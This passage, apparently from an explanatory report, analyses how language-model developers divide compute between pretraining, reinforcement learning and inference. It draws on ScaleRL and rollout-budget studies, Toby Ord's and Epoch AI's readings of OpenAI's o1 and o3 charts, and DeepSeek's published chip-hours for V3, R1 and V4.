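Khatri and colleagues combined the best existing techniques into a recipe they call ScaleRL. These are the values they fitted for four versions of it:

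| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Exponent B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, up to about 14,000 tokens per answer | 61.0% | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Same, up to about 32,000 tokens per answer | 64.5% | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Same as the first, but 2,048 rollouts per batch instead of 768 | 64.5% | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta | 71.0% | 1.65 | 4,242 |

In the first row, the model makes half of its possible gain in about 2,500 GPU-hours and 93% of it in about 10,000. The gain per tenfold increase in compute is by then about a quarter of what it was at the halfway point, and more RL on the same model with the same recipe can add very little.

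In the second row, the model that leads early ends up behind. If both models start at 30%, the fitted curves reach 54% with short answers and 36% with long answers after 5,000 GPU-hours. A developer that stopped the test there would choose short answers. But the curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, after which long answers do better, eventually by 3.5 points. That difference is not much bigger than the uncertainty in the estimated ceilings, which the researchers put at about 2 points. Larger batches also lead to slower progress and a higher ceiling.

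An RL recipe can also become unstable partway through training. One that resembled DeepSeek's published method did so after about 6,000 GPU-hours, because too many answers were cut off at the length limit. This kind of failure won't show up in small trials, which is one reason RL experiments take so much compute.

Some of the techniques in ScaleRL waste less chip time. In one, the chips that write rollouts receive each new version of the model immediately, even in the middle of an answer, so they wait less. Another drops problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. A third uses more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe but made little difference to the 8-billion-weight model once the other techniques were in place. Removing any one technique from the full recipe barely changed the ceiling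 and mainly slowed learning.

The strongest test of the law was a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. A power law, the usual form for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same data, but the real curve levelled off near 65%. Because the forecast used half of the run, the method has limited use for saving compute on a single long run and is more useful for choosing between recipes before one starts.

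The ceiling depends on the model as well as the recipe. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Similarly, in the chess experiments, Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their smallest RL model, and these ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for versions with a lower pretraining loss. A developer whose RL has nearly reached its ceiling can therefore use new chips to pretrain a better model, which RL can then improve further.

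### Dividing a fixed RL budget

Within RL, there are further choices to make. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied how to divide a fixed number of rollouts:

rollouts = problems per batch × attempts per problem × number of updates

Suppose a developer has enough compute for a million rollouts and uses 32 problems per batch. With 8 attempts per problem, it can update the model about 3,900 times. With 512 attempts, it can make only 61 updates, but each one uses much better information about which attempts work.

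The researchers used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to test this on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then levelled off. On easier problems, which the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time, it levelled off at about 512 attempts, and 2,048 did no better. On hard problems, which the starting model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best number was lower, because many extra attempts went to problems on which the model never succeeded and so learned nothing. Training on a smaller set of problems also lowered the number at which it levelled off.

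Cheng and colleagues attribute the limits of updating more often to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another. More attempts per problem make the gains more even. On the easier set, changing the number of attempts moved the success rate by 9.2%, while changing the number of problems per batch moved it by 1.9%. On the hard set, the two mattered about equally. They recommend choosing the number of attempts based on the budget, using the smallest batch of problems that trains stably, and using the rest of the budget for updates.

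Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem, but they kept the total batch fixed and tested only a narrow range. Most of the gains in the later study came from going well beyond that range, which may explain why the two results look inconsistent.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the reinforcement learning budget among generating rollouts, updating the model and scoring the answers. They trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, keeping total FLOP roughly constant. Each token takes almost five times as much arithmetic at 7 billion weights as at 1.5 billion, so the same budget covers about a fifth as many tokens.

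For the 3-billion-weight model, runs with simple rule-based scoring did best when updates took about 72% of the FLOP. When a second model graded the steps of each answer, the best share for updates fell to about 44%. The grader had 7 billion weights, so scoring used a noticeable part of the budget, and the lower share for updates does not mean that the model needed less learning.

The study is small, and its best split depends on how the results are measured. On two standard mathematics tests, the runs with the most updates usually did best, but a separate model that judged the quality of the reasoning gave its highest scores to a middle setting. The best scores on the mathematics tests ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4% across the scoring methods, with 250 questions from each test, so chance could explain the differences. The training method also adjusted only a small set of added weights and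 used only two attempts per problem. More generally, a learned grader uses chips that the model it trains also needs.

FLOP counts also don't show how the chips are divided between tasks. Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 GPUs to generate rollouts and only 16 to update the model, although an update takes about three times as much arithmetic per token. If all the GPUs were equally busy, each one used for updates did about twelve times as much arithmetic per hour as one used for rollouts. This difference comes from the memory bottleneck in decoding.

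### Does RL sharpen old skills or create new ones?

The value of RL also depends on what it changes in the model. Shen and colleagues describe three positions from 2025. Yue and colleagues argued that RL mostly makes a model choose more reliably among answers it could already produce. Their main evidence was that the original model, given enough attempts, solves at least as many problems as the RL-trained one. Yuan and colleagues argued that RL combines existing skills into new ones. Sun and colleagues found both, with sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

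If RL only makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, a developer should put more compute into pretraining, which widens the range of problems the model can solve. But if RL creates new skills, more compute should go to RL.

The chess results at first seem to support sharpening. RL clearly raised the success rate on a single attempt, but it raised the chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts much less. For the 20-million-weight model, the 16-attempt rate rose quickly at the start of RL and then slowly. For the larger models, it stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly, and extra pretraining often raised it more than spending the same compute on RL did.

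Some of this is arithmetic. A model that solves a puzzle 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If RL raises the single-attempt rate fivefold, to 50%, the 16-attempt rate can rise only to about 100%.

Shen and colleagues tested the sharpening idea more directly by comparing the probability of every legal move before and after RL. If RL only sharpened the probabilities, the new ones would equal the old ones raised to a common power and rescaled. After 750 training steps, the best-fitting power was 1.35, which means sharpening on average, but this fit explained only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

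On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes brought a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After RL, the right move ranked first, although another wrong move still had a large probability. These gains and the losses from strengthened wrong moves partly cancel out, which helps explain the flat result over 16 attempts.

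The study of rollout budgets found a similar division in language models. Cheng and colleagues measured how often all four of a model's attempts succeeded, which reflects reliability, and how often at least one did, which reflects how many problems the model can solve at all. A large number of training attempts mainly improved the first measure on easy problems and the second on hard problems.

RL can only reinforce an answer that the model produces at least occasionally. A correct move with a probability of 1% has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in eight attempts, so training can find it given enough repetition. Both sides are therefore partly right, and part of their dispute is over whether to call this a new skill or a very weak old one, since the model couldn't use it before in either case.

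The value of sharpening to a developer depends on how customers use the model. A customer who can check answers automatically can make 16 attempts and keep a correct one, and may gain more from extra pretraining, but 16 attempts use 16 times as much serving compute as one. If the customer needs one good answer, or the developer is short of serving chips, reliability on the first attempt is worth a lot, as long as RL doesn't lengthen the answers so much that it cancels out the compute saved by making fewer attempts.

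### From small experiments to frontier models

The evidence best supports the general pattern that better pretraining makes later RL more productive. This pattern appears in chess, in the small mathematics model and in the comparison between the 8-billion-weight model and Scout. The percentages have less support.

The chess search stops at 10²¹ FLOP, while frontier models are trained with more than 10²⁵. If RL's share kept rising by four percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach about half of all training compute at that scale. There is no evidence that the trend continues that far, and the three-stage analytical model suggests that it may reverse.

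Pretraining also reduces loss faster in chess than in ordinary text. By the fitted exponents, ten times as much pretraining compute removes about 44% of the remaining reducible loss in chess and about 30% in ordinary text. Returns to pretraining therefore probably diminish sooner in chess, and the point at which RL should get a large share of compute may come later for a language model. A language model also needs pretraining to learn facts, which RL on puzzles would not teach, while a chess model needs very few.

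Other differences favour RL. Shen and colleagues used eight attempts per puzzle for every budget, but Cheng and colleagues found that larger budgets need many more. Shen and colleagues also used a standard method of the kind that ScaleRL outperformed. A better recipe would probably have raised both the return on RL and its best share.

Pretraining and RL are even harder to compare when RL trains only a narrow skill. In chess, pretraining and RL improve the same skill, so one success rate can measure both. A commercial model's pretraining supports everything it does, from translation to programming, while RL on mathematics may help little with other work. Khatri and colleagues found that their law still fitted when they trained one model on mathematics and programming together, but both subjects have answers that a program can check.

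Much commercial work has no such check. A legal memo has no single correct ending, and a grader that judges it uses compute and makes mistakes that RL can reinforce. The chess law includes neither the grader's compute nor its mistakes. Developers have also used far less compute for RL than the shares in the chess experiments would suggest, at least in early cases. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Toby Ord estimated a much smaller benefit from extra RL, using OpenAI's charts for models far closer to the frontier than those in any of these experiments.

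## OpenAI's reasoning models and the dispute over what reinforcement learning buys

Ord's estimate rests on charts that OpenAI published for two reasoning models, o1 in September 2024 and o3 in April 2025. Developers usually keep such charts confidential, so these are among the few public records of how RL scales near the frontier. OpenAI left out the absolute amounts of compute, and much of the dispute is about how reliably the charts can be interpreted.

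### What OpenAI showed with o1 and o3

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) shows o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high school mathematics students in the United States, rising steadily with compute on a logarithmic scale. Its main chart plots accuracy with one attempt per problem against RL compute in one panel and against the compute the trained model uses to think about a problem in the other. OpenAI said the limits on scaling this approach differ substantially from the limits on scaling pretraining, though it was still investigating them.

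OpenAI also reported o1's scores when it makes many attempts at the same problem. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the problems on the 2024 exams, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. So 64 times as much inference added 9 points, and 1,000 times as much added 19. On GPQA-Diamond, the vote among 64 attempts raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. The dispute is mostly about a different use of extra inference, a longer chain of thought within a single attempt.

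In the launch video for o3, OpenAI showed the training progress of o1 and o3 on one chart covering four orders of magnitude of compute. The final o3 used ten times as much as o1. The presenters did not say which kind of compute they meant, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* concludes that it was almost certainly RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25% on AIME. A model with that little compute in total, including pretraining, would probably do very badly on the exam.

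### Better reasoning or longer reasoning

RL makes a model reason better and for longer, but only the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In October 2025, Ord tried to separate these two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed Anthropic had started from.

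Sonnet 3.7's scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against tokens per answer on a logarithmic scale. Ord read the line at the number of tokens the older model used. The line's height above the older model's score at that point is the gain from RL at equal length. The rest of the gain comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
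|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice exams) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Sonnet 3.7's longest answers on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, who collected the data, had attributed about half of the gain to RL and about half to longer thinking. They counted everything Sonnet 3.7 gained with thinking switched off as the effect of RL. But even with thinking off, it wrote about twice as many tokens as the older model, which Ord's method corrects for.

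Ord's split depends on one pair of models from one company. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* warns that Sonnet 3.7 may be more than Sonnet 3.5 with reasoning training. Ord reasonably replies that any other improvement would have raised the gain at equal length and made RL look better than it was. The percentages show that most of the gain requires the developer to use more compute for serving, but they don't measure how much RL matters. The older model could not have made good use of a chain of thought 30 times as long, so the 28-point gain on MATH needed both the training and the tokens.

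### Ord's exchange rates

The Sonnet comparison covers only the step from a model without reasoning training to one with it. In late 2025, Ord re-examined the two o1 panels in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to find the effect of further RL. Over an almost exactly hundredfold increase in compute, o1's score rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more thinking (right panel) and from about 33% to 66% with more RL (left panel).

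The thinking line therefore rises about 30 points for each OOM and the RL line about half as fast. Within the middle of the scale, Ord's reading amounts to

gain in points ≈ 30 × OOMs of thinking + 15 × OOMs of RL

Going from 20% to 80% is a rise of 60 points, which takes two OOMs of thinking or four OOMs of RL, hence his figure of 10,000 times more RL. That figure is rounded. A rise of 33 points over two OOMs is 16.5 points per OOM, and at that rate 60 points takes about 4,300 times more RL. The o3 chart runs from about 26% to 88% over four OOMs, which gives about 7,400 times more.

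Ord found a similar pattern in charts of score against tokens. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, so o3's tenfold increase in RL was worth about half an order of magnitude of thinking, as the formula predicts. o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August 2025, on GPQA Diamond and on SWE-bench, a test of programming. This fits the formula if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3, but Ord infers that figure from the pattern, so the comparison can't confirm it. As he wrote about the Sonnet models, comparisons between released models also include improvements unrelated to RL.

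To extend the comparison to pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates, one by Villalobos and Atkinson, that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, that step takes about 1,000,000 times more RL.

| Same gain from | Pretraining | Thinking per answer | RL |
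|---|---|---|---|
| A step like o1 to o3 | about 2 times | about 3 times | 10 times |
| 20% to 80% on AIME | about 20 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

The upper two pretraining figures follow from the bottom row. The pretraining column is the least reliable because it combines a slope from a mathematics exam with estimates that come partly from programs playing board games. With the unrounded slope from the o1 panel, the figure of one million falls to about 300,000, which is still impractical. Ord calculated that a millionfold increase in training compute for Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres of 200,000 GPUs. The run would use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

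Ord links the small gains from RL to how little a model learns from it. He estimates that each FLOP of RL provides less than a ten-thousandth of the information that a FLOP of next-token prediction does. A constant difference in efficiency would shift the RL line to the right without flattening it. For the line to be flatter, RL has to become less efficient as training continues, and longer rollouts could be one cause. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total tokens grow with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many updates, which alone could halve the slope. A developer could avoid some of this by limiting answer length, though in the ScaleRL experiments a shorter limit also led to a lower performance ceiling.

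### Why RL was cheap at first

On these rates RL looks like a terrible purchase, yet Ord calls it a good deal so far. The reason is that developers began with so little of it. If P is pretraining compute and R is RL compute, ten times more RL multiplies the whole training budget by

(P + 10R) ÷ (P + R)

| RL compute before the increase | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
|---|---|
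| 1% of pretraining | 1.09 times |
| 10% of pretraining | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 9.2 times |

The top row shows Ord's illustration of the step from o1 to o3. The developer spends about 9% more on training for a gain that would otherwise have tripled the cost of every answer. For a company with many users, the savings on serving far exceed the extra training cost. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the same gain requires increasing the total training budget to 5.5 times its previous size.

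xAI seems to have reached parity first. A chart in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4 showed pretraining and RL compute as bars of about the same size. If the bars measure chip time, RL's share of the arithmetic would be smaller, because chips achieve lower utilisation in RL. Either way, xAI had used up the cheap part of the curve. Ord doesn't think the extra RL gave anyone an unusually good return. The leading companies' reasoning models were roughly on a par with OpenAI's, he argues, and so were the models they had started from.

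Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model without reasoning training that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. According to Ord, GPT-4.5 had about ten times the usual pretraining compute. If a developer scales up weights and training text equally, ten times the pretraining compute gives about 3.2 times as many weights, and each token takes 3.2 times as much arithmetic, both in RL rollouts and in answers to customers. A smaller model therefore gave OpenAI about three times as many rollouts for the same RL compute and about three times as many answers from the same serving chips.

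By Ord's rates, this choice looks reasonable for 2025. A hundredfold increase in RL helps about as much as 4.6 times more pretraining, and a developer whose RL starts at 1% of pretraining can get that increase by doubling the training budget. The 2025 case is a poor guide to later choices, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 both benefited from gains that a developer can get only once.

### Epoch AI's reply

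Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, more thinking usually costs less than more RL. Epoch AI adds that Ord may understate the return on inference, because he mostly leaves out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

Ord and Epoch AI also agree that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of thinking. Epoch AI's example is the long software tasks that the research organisation METR uses to test AI systems. No exchange rate between RL and inference applies to such tasks, because no amount of inference would replace the missing RL. But the developer still pays a large inference bill for the new ability, because harder tasks tend to take more steps.

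Epoch AI disputes Ord's estimate of the slope, objecting that the o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis and that Ord reads slopes off a few points. The first objection is weak, because Ord's revised paper reproduces a version of the chart on which OpenAI marked the relative compute, and that version confirms the hundredfold range. The second is stronger. If the RL panel ran from 30% to 70%, going from 20% to 80% would take 1,000 times as much compute instead of 4,300 times. The o3 chart is less sensitive to such differences in reading because it covers twice as many orders of magnitude, but it comes from the same company and uses the same exam.

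Epoch AI also argues that a better RL recipe can make the line steeper. In the experiments of Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method from DeepSeek. If OpenAI doubled its slope, a tenfold increase in RL compute would improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, and the factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI has probably improved its recipe a lot since o1 and o3, because it had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when RL was a tiny part of its training compute.

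This is plausible, but the ScaleRL comparison is limited evidence for it. Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI, as Epoch AI notes, and their curves flattened out at a ceiling that better recipes usually raised by only a few points. A recipe that improves a model faster but levels off at nearly the same score saves compute early on and adds little afterwards. Harder problems can start a new curve, though, and Epoch AI expects much of the improvement to come from better and more varied tasks.

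AIME also can't measure what RL does outside mathematics. Epoch AI says that since o3, developers have put much of their effort into using RL in new fields instead of pushing it as far as possible in mathematics and programming. That would make the old charts a bad guide to RL's value. Ord is more pessimistic. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he points out that RL improves only skills whose results someone can verify and that the industry cares enough to train. Benchmarks mostly test those skills, so he thinks benchmark gains now overstate progress on everything else.

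### The falling cost of the same result

Epoch AI also argues that the extra inference gets cheaper quickly. To score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. That is a rate of about fivefold a year, at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough estimate that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

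Several changes lower the cost of a given task. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones and teach models to be briefer, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Better serving software reduces the work per token, and newer chips make each FLOP cheaper. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If the cost fell tenfold a year, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it fell fivefold a year, the job would cost $10,000 and then $2,000.

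Epoch AI cautions that a model may need a minimum number of weights to act reliably as a general agent, and that heavily distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) tend to be brittle. It adds that these distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks, so the measured fall may be faster than the real one.

With costs falling 5 to 10 times a year, it takes about one and a half to two years to cancel a thirtyfold increase in tokens per answer. The extra burden from any one model is therefore temporary, but customers pay for the newest abilities now, and by the time those become cheap, the next model may be using 30 times as many tokens again. Part of the fall comes from better hardware, which doesn't help with chips the developer already has. RL probably accounts for some of the rest, because a model that reasons better needs fewer tokens to reach a given score.

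### Longer chains and more agents

Chains of thought have grown so long since OpenAI's o1 charts that they may be reaching the end of the straight-line trend those charts showed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, can take in 1 million tokens at a time, so a longer chain has to replace its earlier parts with summaries. Ord guesses that further thinking helps somewhat less after that point, and that using several agents may then become competitive with one longer chain.

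Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports, based on interviews with OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, that the company now sometimes trains models together with other agents and gives them tools to message each other. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. As with o1, training teaches the model a new way to use inference, and most of the cost comes when people use the model.

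How much the extra agents add is unclear. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues from the experiments so far that they mainly solve problems faster. On harder problems, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, a developer with spare serving chips will get more from serving more customers than from running larger groups of agents, except when a single result is very valuable.

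### When RL can grow only as fast as everything else

Epoch AI predicted in May 2025, in its article on how far reasoning models can scale, that the fast growth of RL compute would soon end. OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out about four months apart, while total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. RL compute can grow faster than the total for a while by taking compute from other uses, but not once it makes up most of the budget.

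The time until then depends on the size of the gap:

months = gap in OOMs ÷ (monthly growth of RL − monthly growth of the total, both in OOMs)

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, the gap between them shrinks by about 0.2 orders of magnitude a month. A gap of two orders of magnitude would close in 10 months, and a gap of three in 15. Epoch AI could only estimate the gap. It put RL for DeepSeek-R1, a model about as good as o1, at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and the largest training runs at over 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a gap of about 2.2 orders of magnitude, which would close by about the spring of 2026 at those rates.

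Estimates differ even for DeepSeek's RL compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 20% of the pretraining compute, while Khatri and colleagues gave 3.75% for R1-Zero, a related model. Some reasoning models used much less. Nvidia used 140,000 H100-hours on RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, under 1% of the compute Meta had used to pretrain the original model. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 0.01%. But both models were first trained on reasoning written by stronger models, so their RL compute is weak evidence of what it takes to advance the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions.

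Growth in RL compute slows sharply after parity. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, it increases 1,000-fold in a year, which by Ord's rates is worth about 30 times as much thinking. If it grows fourfold a year, the increase is worth twice as much thinking. Josh You's later figures for OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending suggest that the ceiling on growth has stayed in the same range. A developer that gets more chips can exceed this ceiling once by expanding RL without taking compute from pretraining, but the next increase requires more chips.

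Epoch AI also warned that RL might stall sooner if developers run out of suitable problems or have to spend too much on experiments to find good ones.

Grok 4 reached parity earlier than Epoch AI had forecast. The other leading developers probably reached it later, if they have reached it at all. In February 2026, Ord still thought RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining. That is hard to reconcile with his own illustration, in which o3's RL was already about a tenth of its pretraining. If GPT-5 had then used ten times as much RL as o3, it would have reached parity in August 2025. Either o3 used less RL than in the illustration, or the increase from o3 to GPT-5 was smaller than expected from Ord's pattern. Outsiders can't tell which without figures from OpenAI.

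Ord has also pushed back his estimate of when cheap scaling will end. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, allowed for one more tenfold increase in RL compute after GPT-5. The November revision allowed for a tenfold or hundredfold increase. By February he expected a tenfold increase up to the size of pretraining and another tenfold beyond it, since GPT-4.5 had shown that OpenAI could afford a run that large. He now expects only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

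The models released so far in 2026 are consistent with Naam's argument. In October, the economics blogger Noah Smith, who published Naam's article on his site, still described the improvement of the underlying models as steady and impressive. But better training recipes, more pretraining and longer thinking could all produce the same scores, so a year of good progress doesn't show how much RL contributed.

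Ord does not recommend that developers stop scaling RL. In the discussion thread he suggests dividing compute in proportion to how much each doubling improves performance, perhaps 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference. This ratio follows from his estimate that the same gain takes two orders of magnitude more pretraining, six more of RL or three more of inference. RL would then get a quarter of training compute, close to the 28% that Shen and colleagues calculated for their largest chess model. Ord expects pretraining's share to fall as high-quality text runs out. If Epoch AI is right that RL recipes have improved, RL's share should also be higher. A developer with OpenAI's private training curves could calculate by how much.

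## What DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai spent on training and experiments

OpenAI's charts don't show absolute amounts of compute, but some Chinese developers have published theirs. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, has reported the chip-hours used in several training runs. MiniMax, which makes language models and the Hailuo video generators, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM language models, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. All three have far fewer chips than OpenAI.

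### DeepSeek's chip-hours for V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks of weights. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in under two months with 2,048 H800s. The reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, was made from the same pretrained model using 512 H800s.

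The V3 hours come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the R1 hours from the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* that *Nature* published in September 2025.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and RL | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: RL | 101,000 | $202,000 |
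| R1: writing examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

By the usual formula of six operations per active weight per token, pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours, which is plausible, although outsiders have doubted that it could train so good a model for so little. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours.

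The chip-hours DeepSeek published for R1 settle most of the disagreement over how much RL it received. Khatri and colleagues' figure of 3.75% for R1-Zero roughly matches its chip-hours as a share of those used to pretrain V3, and all the R1 work comes to 5.5%. Epoch AI's 20% estimate, made in May 2025 before DeepSeek published the hours, was in FLOP. It now looks too high, because the chips would have had to run at or near peak speed throughout the 147,000 hours to do that much arithmetic. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for RL, R1 used 1 to 3% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining.

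The $294,000 total for R1 covers one extra training stage for a developer that already has a model like V3. It excludes an earlier trial of the method on a model with 30 billion weights. DeepSeek ran that trial on older A100 chips and scaled up after it went well. DeepSeek says its V3 costs also exclude earlier research and trial runs.

Over the following year, DeepSeek put a much larger share of its compute into RL. According to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, every model between V3 and V4 used V3's design. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the RL budget for that model exceeded 10% of the pretraining budget. If that means V3's pretraining, the RL budget was at least 266,000 H800-hours, more than 50 times what V3 used for fine-tuning and RL together. V3.2 was pretrained on only another 944 billion tokens, about 6% of V3's original total, mainly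 to learn a form of attention that needs less compute.

### What DeepSeek thinks its models lack

DeepSeek's explanation of its remaining gaps supports both more RL and more pretraining. The company lists too little compute for post-training (the stages after pretraining, mostly fine-tuning and RL) as one of three weaknesses of openly available models. It reports that V3.2 kept improving as the RL budget grew, and expects a larger budget to improve reasoning further. But it attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than the leading closed models had, and planned to fix this with more pretraining.

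An experimental version, V3.2-Speciale, helps separate the two problems. DeepSeek trained it only on reasoning data and reduced the penalty for long answers. The table compares both versions with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro and gives the average number of output tokens in brackets.

| Test | V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% (16,000) | 96.0% (23,000) | 95.0% (15,000) |
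| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% (27,000) | 84.5% (45,000) | 83.3% (18,000) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% (7,000) | 85.7% (16,000) | 91.9% (8,000) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 25.1% (21,000) | 30.6% (35,000) | 37.7% (15,000) |

On the two mathematics tests, Speciale caught up with Gemini by writing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. On the other two tests, which require more knowledge, it wrote at least twice as much as Gemini and still scored 6 to 7 points lower. This is the best evidence in DeepSeek's records against putting new chips into RL alone. The comparison isn't controlled, since Google and DeepSeek trained on different data and Google's compute is not public. DeepSeek also has some reason to blame its gaps on a lack of chips, because it wants more of them.

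DeepSeek gave up some accuracy that its RL could have delivered by keeping tighter length limits in the official V3.2 than in Speciale. Longer answers would have used too much compute, making the model slower and more expensive to run.

### V4 and the return to pretraining

DeepSeek followed its plan with V4, which it previewed in April 2026 in a large version, Pro, and a small one, Flash. A larger V4.1-Flash followed in September. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) report token counts and active weights, which allow rough estimates of pretraining compute with the same formula as for V3. The estimate for V4.1-Flash uses the 16 billion weights that are active when it generates text, rather than the 8 billion it needs when it processes a prompt.

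| Model | Active weights | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Pro came 16 months after V3 and used about three times as much pretraining compute. If compute had grown fourfold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for frontier training, V4-Pro would have used more than six times as much as V3. Its pretraining compute is still less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs had passed by 2025, so DeepSeek's complaint about total FLOP also applies to V4.

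V4-Pro still did better on knowledge. DeepSeek says the model considerably narrowed the gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro but didn't close it, and that its reasoning is three to six months behind the best models. Comparing V4-Pro with V4-Flash is fairer than comparing it with Gemini, because DeepSeek trained both V4 models on nearly the same amount of text. With a larger thinking budget, Flash matched Pro on reasoning tasks but stayed behind on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Extra thinking could therefore replace a bigger model only for some kinds of work.

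DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on almost as much text as V4-Pro, although Flash uses about a quarter as many weights per token. Epoch AI's allocation rule recommends this kind of overtraining for a heavily used model. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that V4-Flash handles about 70% of DeepSeek's agent traffic.

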